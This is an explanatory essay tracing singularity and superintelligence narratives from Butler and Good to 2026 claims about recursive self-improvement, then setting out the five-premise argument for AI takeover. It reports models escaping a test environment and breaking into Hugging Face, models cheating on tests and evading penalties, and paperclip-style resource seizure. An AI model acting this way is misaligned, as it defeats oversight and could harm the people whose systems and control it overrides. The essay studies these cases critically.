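# Singularity and superintelligence narratives: how they shape expectations about AI, and what their critics say

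## The main stories about advanced AI and where they came from

Singularity and superintelligence narratives are accounts of a future in which machines surpass human intelligence and radically change human life. Mathematicians, novelists, philosophers and company founders have told versions of them for more than a century. Four versions matter most today. In one, technological progress accelerates until nobody can follow it. In another, a machine far more intelligent than people takes control from them. Transhumanists and accelerationists tell a hopeful version, in which advanced technology frees people from ageing and scarcity, so it makes sense to develop it sooner. In the Marxist version, employers replace workers with AI and so change or wreck the capitalist system they profited from.

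A narrative is an account that orders past, present and future events into a plot with causes, actors and an ending. Calling an account a narrative does not imply that it is true or false.

### The terms

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual tasks, though definitions vary. Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, use the term for AI that can match or surpass human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", and they admit that they have no very precise definition in mind. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans in nearly every intellectual domain. Pueyo (2018), in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence*, defines it as AI that would be more effective than people in pursuing virtually every goal. The gap between AGI and superintelligence is large. A system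 could do the work of an ordinary accountant, translator and programmer without outdoing the best mathematician alive.

Several of the stories rely on a mechanism that leads from AGI to superintelligence. One such mechanism is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the work that produces more capable AI systems, in a repeating loop. An intelligence explosion is the very rapid rise in machine intelligence that this loop might cause. The loop might also run slowly, so a person can accept recursive self-improvement and reject an intelligence explosion. The Singularity is a supposed point at which technological change becomes so fast, or whatever drives it so far surpasses humans, that nobody can predict what life will be like afterward.

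An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent and severe loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a billion people and left the rest able to rebuild would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one. Scholars of science and technology also use Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim's term "sociotechnical imaginary" for a collectively held and institutionally supported vision of a desirable or feared future that technology brings about. Institutional support distinguishes an imaginary from a popular novel, so a story about thinking machines becomes part of an imaginary when universities found institutes around it and officials plan for it.

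### One sentence in four forms

People use the sentence "AI systems will design better AI systems" in at least four ways, and different evidence would count against each.

- As a narrative: people built machines to save themselves labour, then built one that could design its own successor, and within a few years the successors ran the world.
- As an argument: designing AI is intellectual work; a machine that beats people at all intellectual work beats them at designing AI; so such a machine could design a better one than people can.
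- As a forecast (with an invented number): there is a 40 per cent chance that by the end of 2030 an AI system will design its successor without human help.
- As a scenario: suppose that a company's AI system designs its successor in March 2029 and the company tells nobody for six months. What could a government do in that time?

An argument fails if a premise is false or the conclusion does not follow. A forecast has a date, so one can score a forecaster after enough forecasts. A scenario only describes what would follow if certain events happened, so showing that it is unlikely does not refute it. A narrative is the hardest to test because every event in it may be possible, but much of its persuasiveness comes from the teller's choices about where to begin, who acts and where the plot stops.

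Most of the famous texts mix the forms, which is one reason why people quarrel over them.

### From coal output to the Singularity

The idea of superintelligence is older than the computer. Pueyo begins his chronology of it in 1863 with the novelist Samuel Butler, who observed under the pen name "Cellarius" that machines were evolving far faster than living things. Butler concluded that unless humanity gave up industry, people would one day be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

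In *A Law of Acceleration*, a chapter of his autobiography dated 1904, the American historian Henry Adams tried to quantify the acceleration of progress. He used the world's coal output as his measure and found that it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He then checked this rate against steamships. A passenger in 1905 could cross the ocean on 30,000 horsepower, and halving that figure every ten years gave 234 horsepower for 1835, which he considered accurate enough. He had no such figures for the centuries before 1800, and wrote that "theory may assume what it likes". He inferred that every American who lived into the year 2000 would know how to control unlimited power.

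Adams was more careful than this suggests. He began the chapter by saying that "images are not arguments", and he acknowledged that the mind would reach its limits if it grew like a vegetable. Five years later, according to Fisher and Severini, he predicted that progress would resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. The prediction was wrong, though progress in 2025 was fast.

The word "singularity" comes from mathematics, where it means a point at which a function is not well behaved, often because its value goes to infinity. Its use for human history goes back to Stanislaw Ulam's obituary of his friend, the mathematician John von Neumann. In *John von Neumann*, Ulam (1958) recalled a conversation about the ever accelerating progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam paraphrased the conversation in one sentence,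 which does not mention thinking machines.

In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (1959), the British statistician I. J. Good wrote that a good enough machine could design a better one, that an "explosion" would follow, and that the result might be utopia or the extermination of the human race. His better-known paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), opens with the claim that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He defined this as a machine that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Retellings sometimes omit this condition. For example, a collection of Good's quotations on the site organism.earth ends the sentence just before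 it.

Good also thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his forecasting but doesn't affect his argument about design, since that argument doesn't depend on a date.

Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and science-fiction writer, applied Ulam's word to Good's mechanism. He recalled first using the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982, and he published the idea in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity* records both statements. In *Omni* he compared the coming transition to the centre of a black hole and complained that writers could now set an intelligible story more than a century ahead only if a nuclear war came in between.

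Ten years later, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), presented at a NASA-sponsored symposium, gave the idea its standard form. Vinge wrote that superhuman intelligence might come from computers, from networks that "wake up", from close links between people and machines, or from biology. He would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He argued that laws could not stop it, because the competitive advantage was so great that a ban would only ensure that someone else got there first. He knew he was using "singularity" differently from von Neumann, who seemed to him to have meant ordinary progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence essential to the idea. He also described what would happen if he were wrong. Hardware improvements would level off in the early 2000s, and nothing would ever "wake up".

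The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the Singularity in books published in 1990, 2005 and 2024. He extended the trend in computer hardware back almost to the Big Bang and forward to the mid-2040s, when he predicted that human and artificial intelligence would merge. Pueyo records that *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) became a bestseller and that institutions followed, including an annual Singularity Summit from 2006 and a Singularity University with Google, Nokia and Cisco among its corporate founders.

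In *Superintelligence*, published in July 2014, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom asked whether people could keep control of a superintelligence. He treated its arrival as likely, where Vinge had treated it as inevitable, and took his dates from surveys of experts rather than from Vinge's and Kurzweil's arguments about timing. That October Elon Musk, the head of Tesla, guessed that AI was probably humanity's biggest existential threat, and in January 2015 Bill Gates said he agreed.

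The vocabulary then reached governments. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a warning about extinction from AI, signed by the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton among others. Less than two weeks later António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, said that the world must take such warnings seriously. Fisher and Severini object that he presented the warnings as the verdict of experts, when experts were deeply divided about them.

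Company leaders went from predicting the Singularity to saying it had begun. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, titled a June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity", and in July 2026 he said that "we are now in the singularity". In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, told the International Monetary Fund that the Singularity had begun that year.

### Three meanings of "Singularity"

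Whether Altman and Clark are right depends on which Singularity they mean. Yudkowsky (2007), who founded the institute behind the Singularity Summit, distinguished three versions of the idea, each with a modest core claim and a much bolder one.

He called the first accelerating change. Its core claim is that people expect about as much change as they have seen in their own lifetimes, but technology feeds on itself and speeds up. The strong claim is that change follows smooth, typically exponential curves, so one can predict with fair precision when AI will arrive. Kurzweil advocates this view, and Adams's argument about coal also fits here.

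The event horizon story is named after the boundary of a black hole, past which an outside observer sees nothing. Its core claim is that minds better than human ones will make the future different in kind from anything before. Its strong claim is that this future is absolutely unpredictable, because only a mind at least as intelligent could know what a superhuman mind would do. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. You would have to play at Deep Blue's level to know where it would move. But a weak player can still predict with confidence who will win, so the example doesn't show that the future is absolutely unpredictable.

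An intelligence explosion, in its core version, is a feedback loop in which smarter minds use their intelligence to make minds smarter still. In the strong version, each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction, and intelligence keeps growing until it meets physical limits. If the average were only 0.9, the process would die out after about ten improvements in all. Yudkowsky lists Good and himself as proponents of the intelligence explosion.

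He observed that the three core claims support one another, but the three strong claims tend to conflict. Suppose someone predicts what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. Under the strong event horizon claim, the future after that arrival is unpredictable. Under the strong explosion claim, progress should have left its old curve long before 2099.

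This test works well for classifying claims but less well for classifying people. Yudkowsky places Vinge under the event horizon, but Vinge also used hardware trends to estimate when the singularity would happen, explained it by machines that build better machines, and offered guesses about life afterwards. Altman is also hard to place. In 2025 he wrote that humanity was already past the event horizon, but in July 2026 he described the singularity as a single exponential curve with no decisive tipping point. The later statement describes accelerating change, and a reader can accept it fully and still doubt that an intelligence explosion has started.

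### Where a belief comes from and whether it is true

Yudkowsky complained that "Singularity" also had a fourth meaning, popular among people who hadn't encountered any of the three theses. They concluded that it must be "geek religion" because some nerds expected something enormous to happen. Rejecting a belief because of its origin, without looking at the grounds for it, is called the genetic fallacy.

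People often explain views about AI by where those views come from, and Fisher and Severini collect several examples. The investor Marc Andreessen calls people who warn about AI naive ideologues, or opportunists who would profit from regulation. Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, two critics of the AI industry, trace techno-optimism to a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism and eugenics. Hinton attributes his own fear of extinction to being "mildly depressed". Even if all of these explanations are correct, whether AI endangers anyone is still an open question, because the origin of a belief doesn't determine whether it is true.

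The origin of a claim matters when testimony is the only evidence for it. If the only reason to believe a predicted date is that experts gave it, one should ask who chose the experts and what they stood to gain. If people would have come to hold a belief whether or not it was true, the fact that they hold it is not evidence for or against it.

Histories of the Singularity often begin with vonNeumann, but his distinction proves little about whether the idea is right. Ulam judged von Neumann's political forecasts before and during the Second World War to be mostly correct to an amazing degree, but wrote that he was wrong after the war, when he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate.

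### The four stories compared

Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to overcome biological limits such as ageing, death and limited intelligence. Accelerationists want to speed up technological or capitalist change but disagree about why and for whom. Marxists base their arguments on surplus value, the value that workers produce beyond their wages and that employers keep.

The four types overlap. Kurzweil combines the first and the third. Pueyo, a critic of economic growth but not a Marxist, imagines a takeover in which superintelligent systems serve the market faithfully rather than rebel. Competition favours the firms that retain the most earnings, and wages fall to subsistence or to nothing. The stories also imply very different courses of action, and people who act on one of them may help bring about its ending.

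| Story | Driving force | Main actor | Ending | What its tellers ask people to do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway progress | Technology that feeds on itself | Inventors and firms, later the machines | A Singularity that nobody can see past | Expect far more change than in the past, and prepare |
| Takeover | A race to build AI whose goals may not match human ones | A superintelligent system | Loss of human control, perhaps extinction | Solve the problem of control first; slow down or stop |
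| Transhumanist or accelerationist promise | The wish to escape biological limits; market competition | Engineers, founders and investors | Longer lives, enhanced minds, abundance | Build faster and remove obstacles |
| Marxist account | The employers' pursuit of surplus value | Owners of capital and workers | Disputed: deeper domination, a crisis of profit, or common ownership | Organise, and contest who owns the machines |

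## The argument from accelerating progress

The story of runaway progress rests on an argument that several people developed over decades. Kurzweil contributed a trend, Good a mechanism, Vinge a reason why nobody would stop it, and the philosopher David Chalmers a version with explicit premises. Each version depends on an assumption about how fast intelligence would grow, and a small change in it turns the predicted explosion into slow improvement.

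### Kurzweil's chain of S-curves

In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Kurzweil proposed a "law of accelerating returns": evolutionary systems, including technology, tend to change exponentially. The performance of a single technology usually follows an S-curve, rising slowly at first, then quickly, then levelling off as engineers exhaust the method. Kurzweil claims that when a technology nears this limit, people invent another that gets past it, as when computing moved from electromechanical relays to vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. In his account, the successive S-curves together form one long exponential.

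Kurzweil also gave a reason why the chain should continue. Let V be the power of computers and W the knowledge of how to design them. More knowledge makes better computers, so V is proportional to W. Better computers help people learn, so W grows at a rate proportional to V. W therefore grows at a rate proportional to its own size, which makes its growth exponential. Kurzweil added that people spend exponentially more on computing, so the growth rate itself rises. In 2001 he concluded that the twenty-first century would bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the 2001 rate. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) cites Kurzweil's 2005 book for a date of around 2029 for human-level AI.

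The argument is weakest where it assumes that another S-curve will follow each one. Engineers found a successor to the vacuum tube, but that doesn't guarantee a successor to every later technology. Airliners reached about 900 kilometres an hour around 1960 and still fly at roughly that speed. People who draw a chain of S-curves in hindsight also tend to choose technologies that had successors.

Kurzweil has been more accurate about hardware than about its effects. In 1999 he predicted that by 2019 computers would be largely invisible, with images projected onto the retina, and that life expectancy would be over one hundred. Computers became far cheaper, but neither prediction came true.

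### From a better machine to an explosion

Good's argument does not depend on a trend of accelerating progress. Because an ultraintelligent machine would surpass people in every intellectual activity, it could design better machines than they can. Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

Everything before "unquestionably" follows from the definition, provided that somebody builds the machine, but the explosion doesn't. Suppose that the first machine designs a successor 10 per cent better than itself, which designs one 5 per cent better, which designs one 2.5 per cent better, and so on. Every machine improves on its maker, yet none is more than about 21 per cent better than the first. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) object to Good's "unquestionably" on the same ground, arguing that an explosion may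 not follow if ideas become harder to find or if part of the loop becomes a bottleneck.

Vinge added an argument about speed. He expected superhuman minds to create still more intelligent ones "on a still-shorter time scale", and compared this change to the rise of human intelligence. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by trying out plans in their heads. He thought a machine that ran such mental simulations at much higher speed would leave people as far behind as people left the animals.

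Vinge also extended Good's argument by arguing that competition would defeat any ban. Good had shown at most that a machine could improve itself, and competition gave people a reason to let it. It is plausible but not certain that a ban would fail. Local opposition stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026, according to a count by *The Economist* cited by Cunningham and colleagues. Vinge could answer that the developers will build elsewhere.

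Competition can't close the gap in Good's argument, though. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) models AI research as a loop in which better AI makes later research more productive while further progress gets harder. In its simplest model, more money, chips or staff speed up progress but don't change whether improvements grow or fade from one generation to the next. So a race could bring the outcome sooner, but it wouldn't turn fading improvements into an explosion.

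Chalmers tried to close the gap in *The Singularity* (2010). He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an ordinary person, "AI+" for one more intelligent than any person, and "AI++" for one that exceeds the cleverest person by as much as that person exceeds a mouse. He argued that people will build AI, AI will lead to AI+, and AI+ will lead to AI++, unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it.

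The second step assumes that people will build AI by a method they can extend, for instance by adding computing power. The third assumes what Chalmers called the proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence always brings at least a proportional gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If a machine 10 per cent more intelligent can build a successor 10 per cent more intelligent again, the improvements don't shrink as they did in the example above.

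Chalmers supported the thesis mainly by comparing Alan Turing with an average person. Turing was only somewhat better at design, but he designed a computer, while the average person designed nothing important. The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, objects that this is a single observation from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. He also objects that Chalmers conflates intelligence with design ability. Some of Turing's contemporaries were probably more intelligent than he was but couldn't have designed a computer.

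Chalmers can answer the second objection by framing the whole argument in terms of design ability, as Thorstad acknowledges. The argument then works only if better designers build machines that are proportionately better designers. Turing's machines arguably couldn't design anything, so his example doesn't support this premise. But AI systems now do part of the work of building their successors, so researchers can begin to measure how much a better system contributes.

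### Why the growth law decides the ending

Suppose the proportionality thesis is true and each generation of machines is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last. If every generation takes a year to build, intelligence grows by 10 per cent a year, which is ordinary exponential growth. If more intelligent machines also work proportionately faster, as Vinge expected, the first generation takes a year, the next about 11 months, the next about 10, and so on. Infinitely many generations then fit into 11 years.

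A simple equation covers these cases and others:

dI/dt = k·I^p

In the equation dI/dt = kI^p, I is the level of intelligence, t is time in years, and k sets the initial speed. The exponent p describes how strongly intelligence feeds back into its own growth. Suppose I starts at 1 and k is 0.1 a year. If p = 0.5, the level after t years is (1 + 0.05t)². If p = 1, it is e^(0.1t). If p = 2, it is 1/(1 − 0.1t), which becomes infinite at year ten.

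| Year | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2.00 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | none |

All three curves start at the same speed, and in each, intelligence helps produce more intelligence. Only the last has a singularity in the mathematical sense. After five years, the curves are still too close to tell apart with a rough measure of intelligence.

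The equation is only an illustration, and nobody has measured p for intelligence, partly because intelligence has no natural unit. If I grows exponentially, its logarithm grows linearly, so a psychologist who reported the logarithm would find p = 0 for the same history. Real quantities also don't become infinite, so if the equation gives an infinite value, it must have stopped applying some time before.

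Thorstad objects largely to how fast the Singularity literature assumes intelligence will grow. Exponential growth can be slow. At 2 per cent a year, for example, a thousandfold rise takes about 350 years. Most defenders therefore assume something faster. Thorstad cites a model of Bostrom's in which intelligence takes 7.5 months to double but becomes infinite by month 18. He compares this with world population, which grew at an accelerating rate for much of the twentieth century. In 1960, Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published a model in which population became infinite by 2026. It is now a little over eight billion, and Thorstad cites a United Nations projection that it will level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

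### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad accepts for the sake of argument that machines might reach human-level intelligence, but he doubts that they would then improve at an accelerating rate through many generations. He thinks that claim is so unusual that its defenders need unusually good evidence, and he gives four reasons to expect slower growth.

**Ideas get harder to find.** Researchers make the easy discoveries first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of drug research, adjusted for inflation, produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States. In the 2000s it produced less than one. Moore's law continued from 1971 to 2014 only because the industry added enough labour and money to offset an eighteenfold fall in the productivity of semiconductor research. Thorstad argues that intelligent machines would face the same decline, because the remaining problems are harder no matter who works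 on them.

The best reply starts from the same example. Chips kept improving for four decades, even as ideas got harder to find, because the number of researchers grew. In most fields that number can't grow very fast, but a company that has automated AI research can run more copies of its AI researcher, and each discovery makes the copies better or cheaper. Historical evidence suggests that existing discoveries alone don't sustain accelerating progress, but the model by Cunningham and colleagues adds a second route, in which discoveries improve AI systems and those systems make more discoveries. Thorstad's figures don't measure that second route. His objection shows that the loop would have to overcome the growing difficulty of finding ideas, but leaves open whether it is strong enough to do so.

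A process with many parts can go no faster than its slowest part, or bottleneck, allows. If a programmer makes nine-tenths of a program's work instantaneous, the whole program runs only ten times faster. Several parts of AI research could be bottlenecks. Experiments need computing power, and by one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, they used about 90 per cent of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, while final training runs used only 10 per cent. Good data and human judgement about which ideas to pursue may also run short.

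A tenfold acceleration would still be enormous, so a bottleneck may limit an explosion without making it harmless. It's also unclear how tight the bottlenecks are. Whitfill and Cunningham (2026), two of the economists behind the same model, don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. That is still far from showing that one will happen, which is what Thorstad asks for.

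The best transistors are only about ten times the width of an atom. Chips overheat if engineers push too much energy through them, and new factories cost billions of dollars. Thorstad expects any route to better AI to meet limits like these eventually.

Nearly everyone, including Yudkowsky, agrees that physical limits would eventually stop an intelligence explosion, but they disagree about where those limits are. The human brain runs on about 20 watts, so physics allows human-level intelligence on very little energy, and nobody has given a reason why the limit should be just above human level. Software can also improve without smaller transistors. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026 better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700.

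**Capability grows more slowly than its inputs.** In chess, Go, protein folding and weather prediction, exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in performance. Transistor counts increased about 33-million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

The significance of a linear gain depends on the scale. In chess's Elo rating system, a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one at any level, so a steady rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. This rebuts the claim that gains in performance have been small, but it doesn't address the concern that they depend on growing inputs. Developers have increased the computing power they use for training four- or fivefold every year since 2010. If money or electricity limits that growth, the gains that depended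 on it will slow too.

### Newport's charge

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, the computer scientist Newport (2026) rejects the argument more bluntly. He writes that nobody knows how to build a superintelligent machine or whether one is possible, and that larger language models won't be nearly enough. He thinks the AI companies avoid this problem by claiming that their models will solve it. He calls self-improvement a "rhetorical crutch" that lets people discuss science fiction solemnly without technical detail.

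Some people do use the idea to fill gaps in their accounts of the future. "The AI will work it out" could fill any such gap, and it explains nothing. But Cunningham and colleagues state the idea precisely enough that evidence could prove it wrong. They break the loop into separate quantities, derive the condition under which it would sustain itself, and list the data that companies would have to publish for anyone to check. Newport's remark that futurists have repeated the idea since the 1960s has no bearing on whether it is true.

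Newport's claim about language models matters more. Defenders can reply that today's models needn't be capable of superintelligence, as long as they speed up the search for whatever comes next. The question is then what kind of research they speed up. Cunningham and colleagues consider it plausible that AI agents will improve algorithms whose results are easy to check, but contribute little to the kind of breakthrough Newport thinks is missing. In that case, AI research could accelerate by its own measures and have much less effect elsewhere.

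### What the current evidence shows

Thorstad wrote that nobody had offered a plausible measure of machine intelligence that kept growing exponentially. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, has since published a candidate. Its "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes in 50% of attempts, measured by how long a skilled person needs. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) puts the doubling time at about 196 days since 2019 and at 89 days since 2024. A constant doubling time means exponential growth, and a shrinking one means growth faster than exponential, so these figures appear to support the narrative of runaway growth.

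But in May 2026 METR warned that its tasks can't reliably measure time horizons longer than 16 hours, and estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least that length. METR also corrected its method in March, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. A change in the doubling time also doesn't show whether the cause is self-improvement or more chips and better training methods. Burtsev argues that rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a self-amplifying loop. A loop may already be amplifying its improvements too slowly for anyone to notice, and a loop that has begun to run away can fade as the remaining problems get harder.

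Whitfill and Cunningham warn that people use "recursive self-improvement" for very different things. Some count any use of AI in AI research, while others reserve the term for research that needs no people or for growth faster than exponential. By the loosest definition, it is well under way. *RSI Is the New AGI* reports from Anthropic's figures that Claude writes 80 per cent of the company's code, up from less than 5 per cent before the release of its coding tool. A second popular figure, from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026), is that engineers were merging about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress, since a longer program is not necessarily better.

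In September 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude "led" 26 per cent of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The ratings came from Anthropic's own models. Yet in its system card for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic reported no sustained twofold acceleration. The two findings are compatible. If the 26 per cent is a share of working time, Claude does that part instantly, and everything else takes as long as before, the work as a whole would go only about 1.35 times as fast.

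METR has also tested agents on a small piece of AI research, the NanoGPT speedrun, in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. The volunteers had made training 33 times faster through 82 improvements. METR gave six AI models a version that people had already heavily optimised and a budget of up to $10,000. The models made only small contributions, according to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*. METR estimates that people need about 16 hours for each further 1% speedup, and they spend much of that time on ideas that fail. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to orchard robots that pick only the low-hanging fruit. The test suggests that ideas get harder to find for machines too, though it covers only one problem.

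Cunningham and colleagues have made the most direct attempt to measure the whole loop. They use algorithmic efficiency, which is higher when a model needs less computing power to reach a given capability and which, unlike intelligence, has a natural unit. They then ask how much the rate of discovery rises when efficiency rises by 1 per cent. If the discovery rate rises by less than 1 per cent (p < 1 in the earlier equation), growth slows unless people keep adding resources. If it rises by exactly 1 per cent (p = 1), growth is exponential, and if it rises by more (p > 1), growth accelerates by itself.

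To estimate the strength of the loop, they multiply three numbers:

- **The return to research.** Algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so has research effort, so they set this to 1.
- **The effect of efficiency on capability.** They measure capability with an index from the research group Epoch AI and get about 6.5.
- **The effect of capability on research.** This is the number that nobody has measured well.

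For the product to exceed 1, each additional point on Epoch's index must raise research productivity by at least 15 per cent (1 divided by 6.5). The estimate of the actual figure comes from a survey in which Anthropic's staff said that Claude made them about four times as productive. Models had gained 16 points since AI gave engineers no clear benefit, so the fourfold gain works out to about 9 per cent a point. This puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, below the threshold of 1. On this estimate, AI helps to improve AI, but progress would slow if people stopped adding chips and researchers.

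The authors call this a very rough calculation, and its result depends heavily on the inputs. They list another estimate in which algorithmic efficiency rises tenfold a year instead of threefold. Using that estimate and changing nothing else lowers the threshold to about 7 per cent, so the same 9 per cent would be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But they also think the fourfold gain is very likely an overestimate. If the real gain was twofold, the 9 per cent drops to about 4 per cent, which is below both thresholds. They also expect the effect of each point to be rising, and an average over 16 points could miss a recent increase.

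In Burtsev's model, improvements also pass between companies through publications, shared software and people who change jobs. The field as a whole could therefore sustain acceleration even if no single company's loop could, and Anthropic's internal figures alone wouldn't show it.

The evidence suggests that a feedback loop exists and is getting stronger. It doesn't show that the loop has passed the point at which progress accelerates by itself, and current data are too poor to show when that would happen.

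### Altman's remark and Vinge's definition

Altman said in July 2026 that the Singularity had arrived, and Elon Musk wrote the same on X. Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind more cautiously placed humanity in the "foothills of the singularity". The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?* quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who complained that none of these executives had defined the term. However, one can test Altman's remark against Vinge's definition.

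Superhuman intelligence is one of two things that Vinge's paper calls the essence of the Singularity. Current systems outperform nearly everyone at some tasks, but high scores weren't enough for Vinge. He wrote in 1993 that a person with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get full marks on any written intelligence test, and he didn't think the Singularity had arrived. A better test is the research on which the runaway depends. Anthropic compared its models with its own researchers on decisions about what to do next in a project, and in April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview made the better choice 64 per cent of the time. That is impressive, but a model that loses about a third of such comparisons isn't far beyond human researchers.

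The other essential feature is an intellectual runaway. Riemer and Peter argue in *Experts say we are not yet in the AI singularity* (University of Sydney, 2026; reprinted by DT Next) that there isn't one. They say that a language model can't learn while it runs, because training has fixed its parameters, and that people start every new round of training. The first point is weak because Vinge's runaway consists of minds that create more intelligent minds, so a model that built a better successor would qualify even if it never changed itself. The point about people is stronger, and it agrees with the estimate of Cunningham and colleagues that the loop can't yet sustain itself.

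Altman made his remark days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident doesn't settle the matter either way. Brian Jackson, an analyst whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed, pointed out that the models were pursuing a task people had set, and that OpenAI could still shut them down. A security failure that people can contain is serious, but it is not the runaway "beyond any hope of control" that Vinge expected.

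By Vinge's definition, Altman was wrong in July 2026. He may have meant accelerating change, since Fortune (2025) had placed him among those who expect a slow take-off. That reading makes his remark easier to accept but much less informative. Vinge's singularity could still arrive within his predicted period, which runs until 2030, and Vinge thought the triggering event might surprise even the researchers involved.

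## The claim that superintelligence would take control

Even if progress does accelerate and somebody builds a superintelligence, showing that it would take control requires a separate argument. That argument doesn't depend on an intelligence explosion, since the same question would arise if the machine took fifty years to reach that level.

### The argument in five premises

Writers divide the argument up differently, but most versions contain these premises:

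1. People build an AI system far more capable than they are.
2. Its goals need not be humane.
3. Most goals make survival and resources useful.
4. The system gains a decisive advantage, so that no person, state or rival system can stop it.
5. People can't correct its goals or shut it down in time.

If all five hold, the system takes control, and people keep only what it happens to leave them as it pursues its goals. A goal here is an outcome that a system's behaviour steers toward. In this sense, a chess program has the goal of checkmate even if it feels nothing.

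The first premise would be false if AI stopped improving near the human level. Thorstad's objections give reasons to think this could happen, but they don't establish that it will. The premise would also be false if governments banned superintelligent systems and the ban held.

The second premise rests on what Bostrom named the orthogonality thesis. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) explains it as the claim that intelligence and final goals are independent, so that any level of intelligence could go with any goal. The thesis would be false if enough intelligence brought good values with it. *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2022) argues that the takeover argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. The machine is supposed to surpass people in general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on one's goals, but orthogonality is plausible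 only for the narrower ability to find means to a given end. A defender can reply that being able to question a goal doesn't guarantee giving it up, since a fraudster may understand every argument against fraud and still commit it.

The thesis implies only that a capable system could have inhumane goals, not that it will. Dogs don't have to be gentle either, but breeders have made most of them so. The argument that superintelligence would take control therefore also depends on the claim that developers can't reliably train humane goals into a system. Paul Christiano, who helped invent one of the main methods for training chatbots and sits on the board of the OpenAI Foundation, thinks the evidence supports this claim. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, Christiano (2026) argues that training produces models that pursue high scores, and that some respond to penalties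 for cheating by cheating more cleverly. This suggests that training can fail to produce the goals developers intend, but it doesn't show that a model that cheats on tests would also seize power.

Bostrom calls the third premise instrumental convergence. In his best-known example, an AI aims to make as many paperclips as possible. It gets rid of people, not out of malice, but because they might switch it off and because their bodies contain material for paperclips. Kasirzadeh pairs this with an example credited to Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, in which a machine, also without malice, takes over the Earth's resources to build supercomputers that would help it prove a mathematical conjecture.

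The premise fails for goals that are modest enough. A system that had to make a hundred paperclips by Friday would seem to have no use for the rest of the planet. Bostrom answered that such a system could never be quite certain it had made a hundred, so it might go on gathering resources to check. But his answer assumes a system that would do anything for even a tiny gain in certainty, and nobody has to build one like that. Resources can also be useful without being worth stealing. Most people could use more money and don't rob banks, partly because the police would probably catch them. A machine has no such reason for restraint if the fourth premise is true.

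The fourth premise would be false if several systems of similar ability kept one another in check, or if factories and laboratories worked too slowly to give anyone a decisive lead. The fifth would be false if people noticed the wrong goals while they could still retrain the system or turn it off.

Someone who gives each premise an 80 per cent chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all five together about a 33 per cent chance. At 90 per cent each the result is 59 per cent, and at 50 per cent each it is 3 per cent. Moderate disagreements about the premises therefore lead to very large disagreements about the conclusion. The calculation covers only this route to disaster, and any others would add to the total probability.

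### Three tellings

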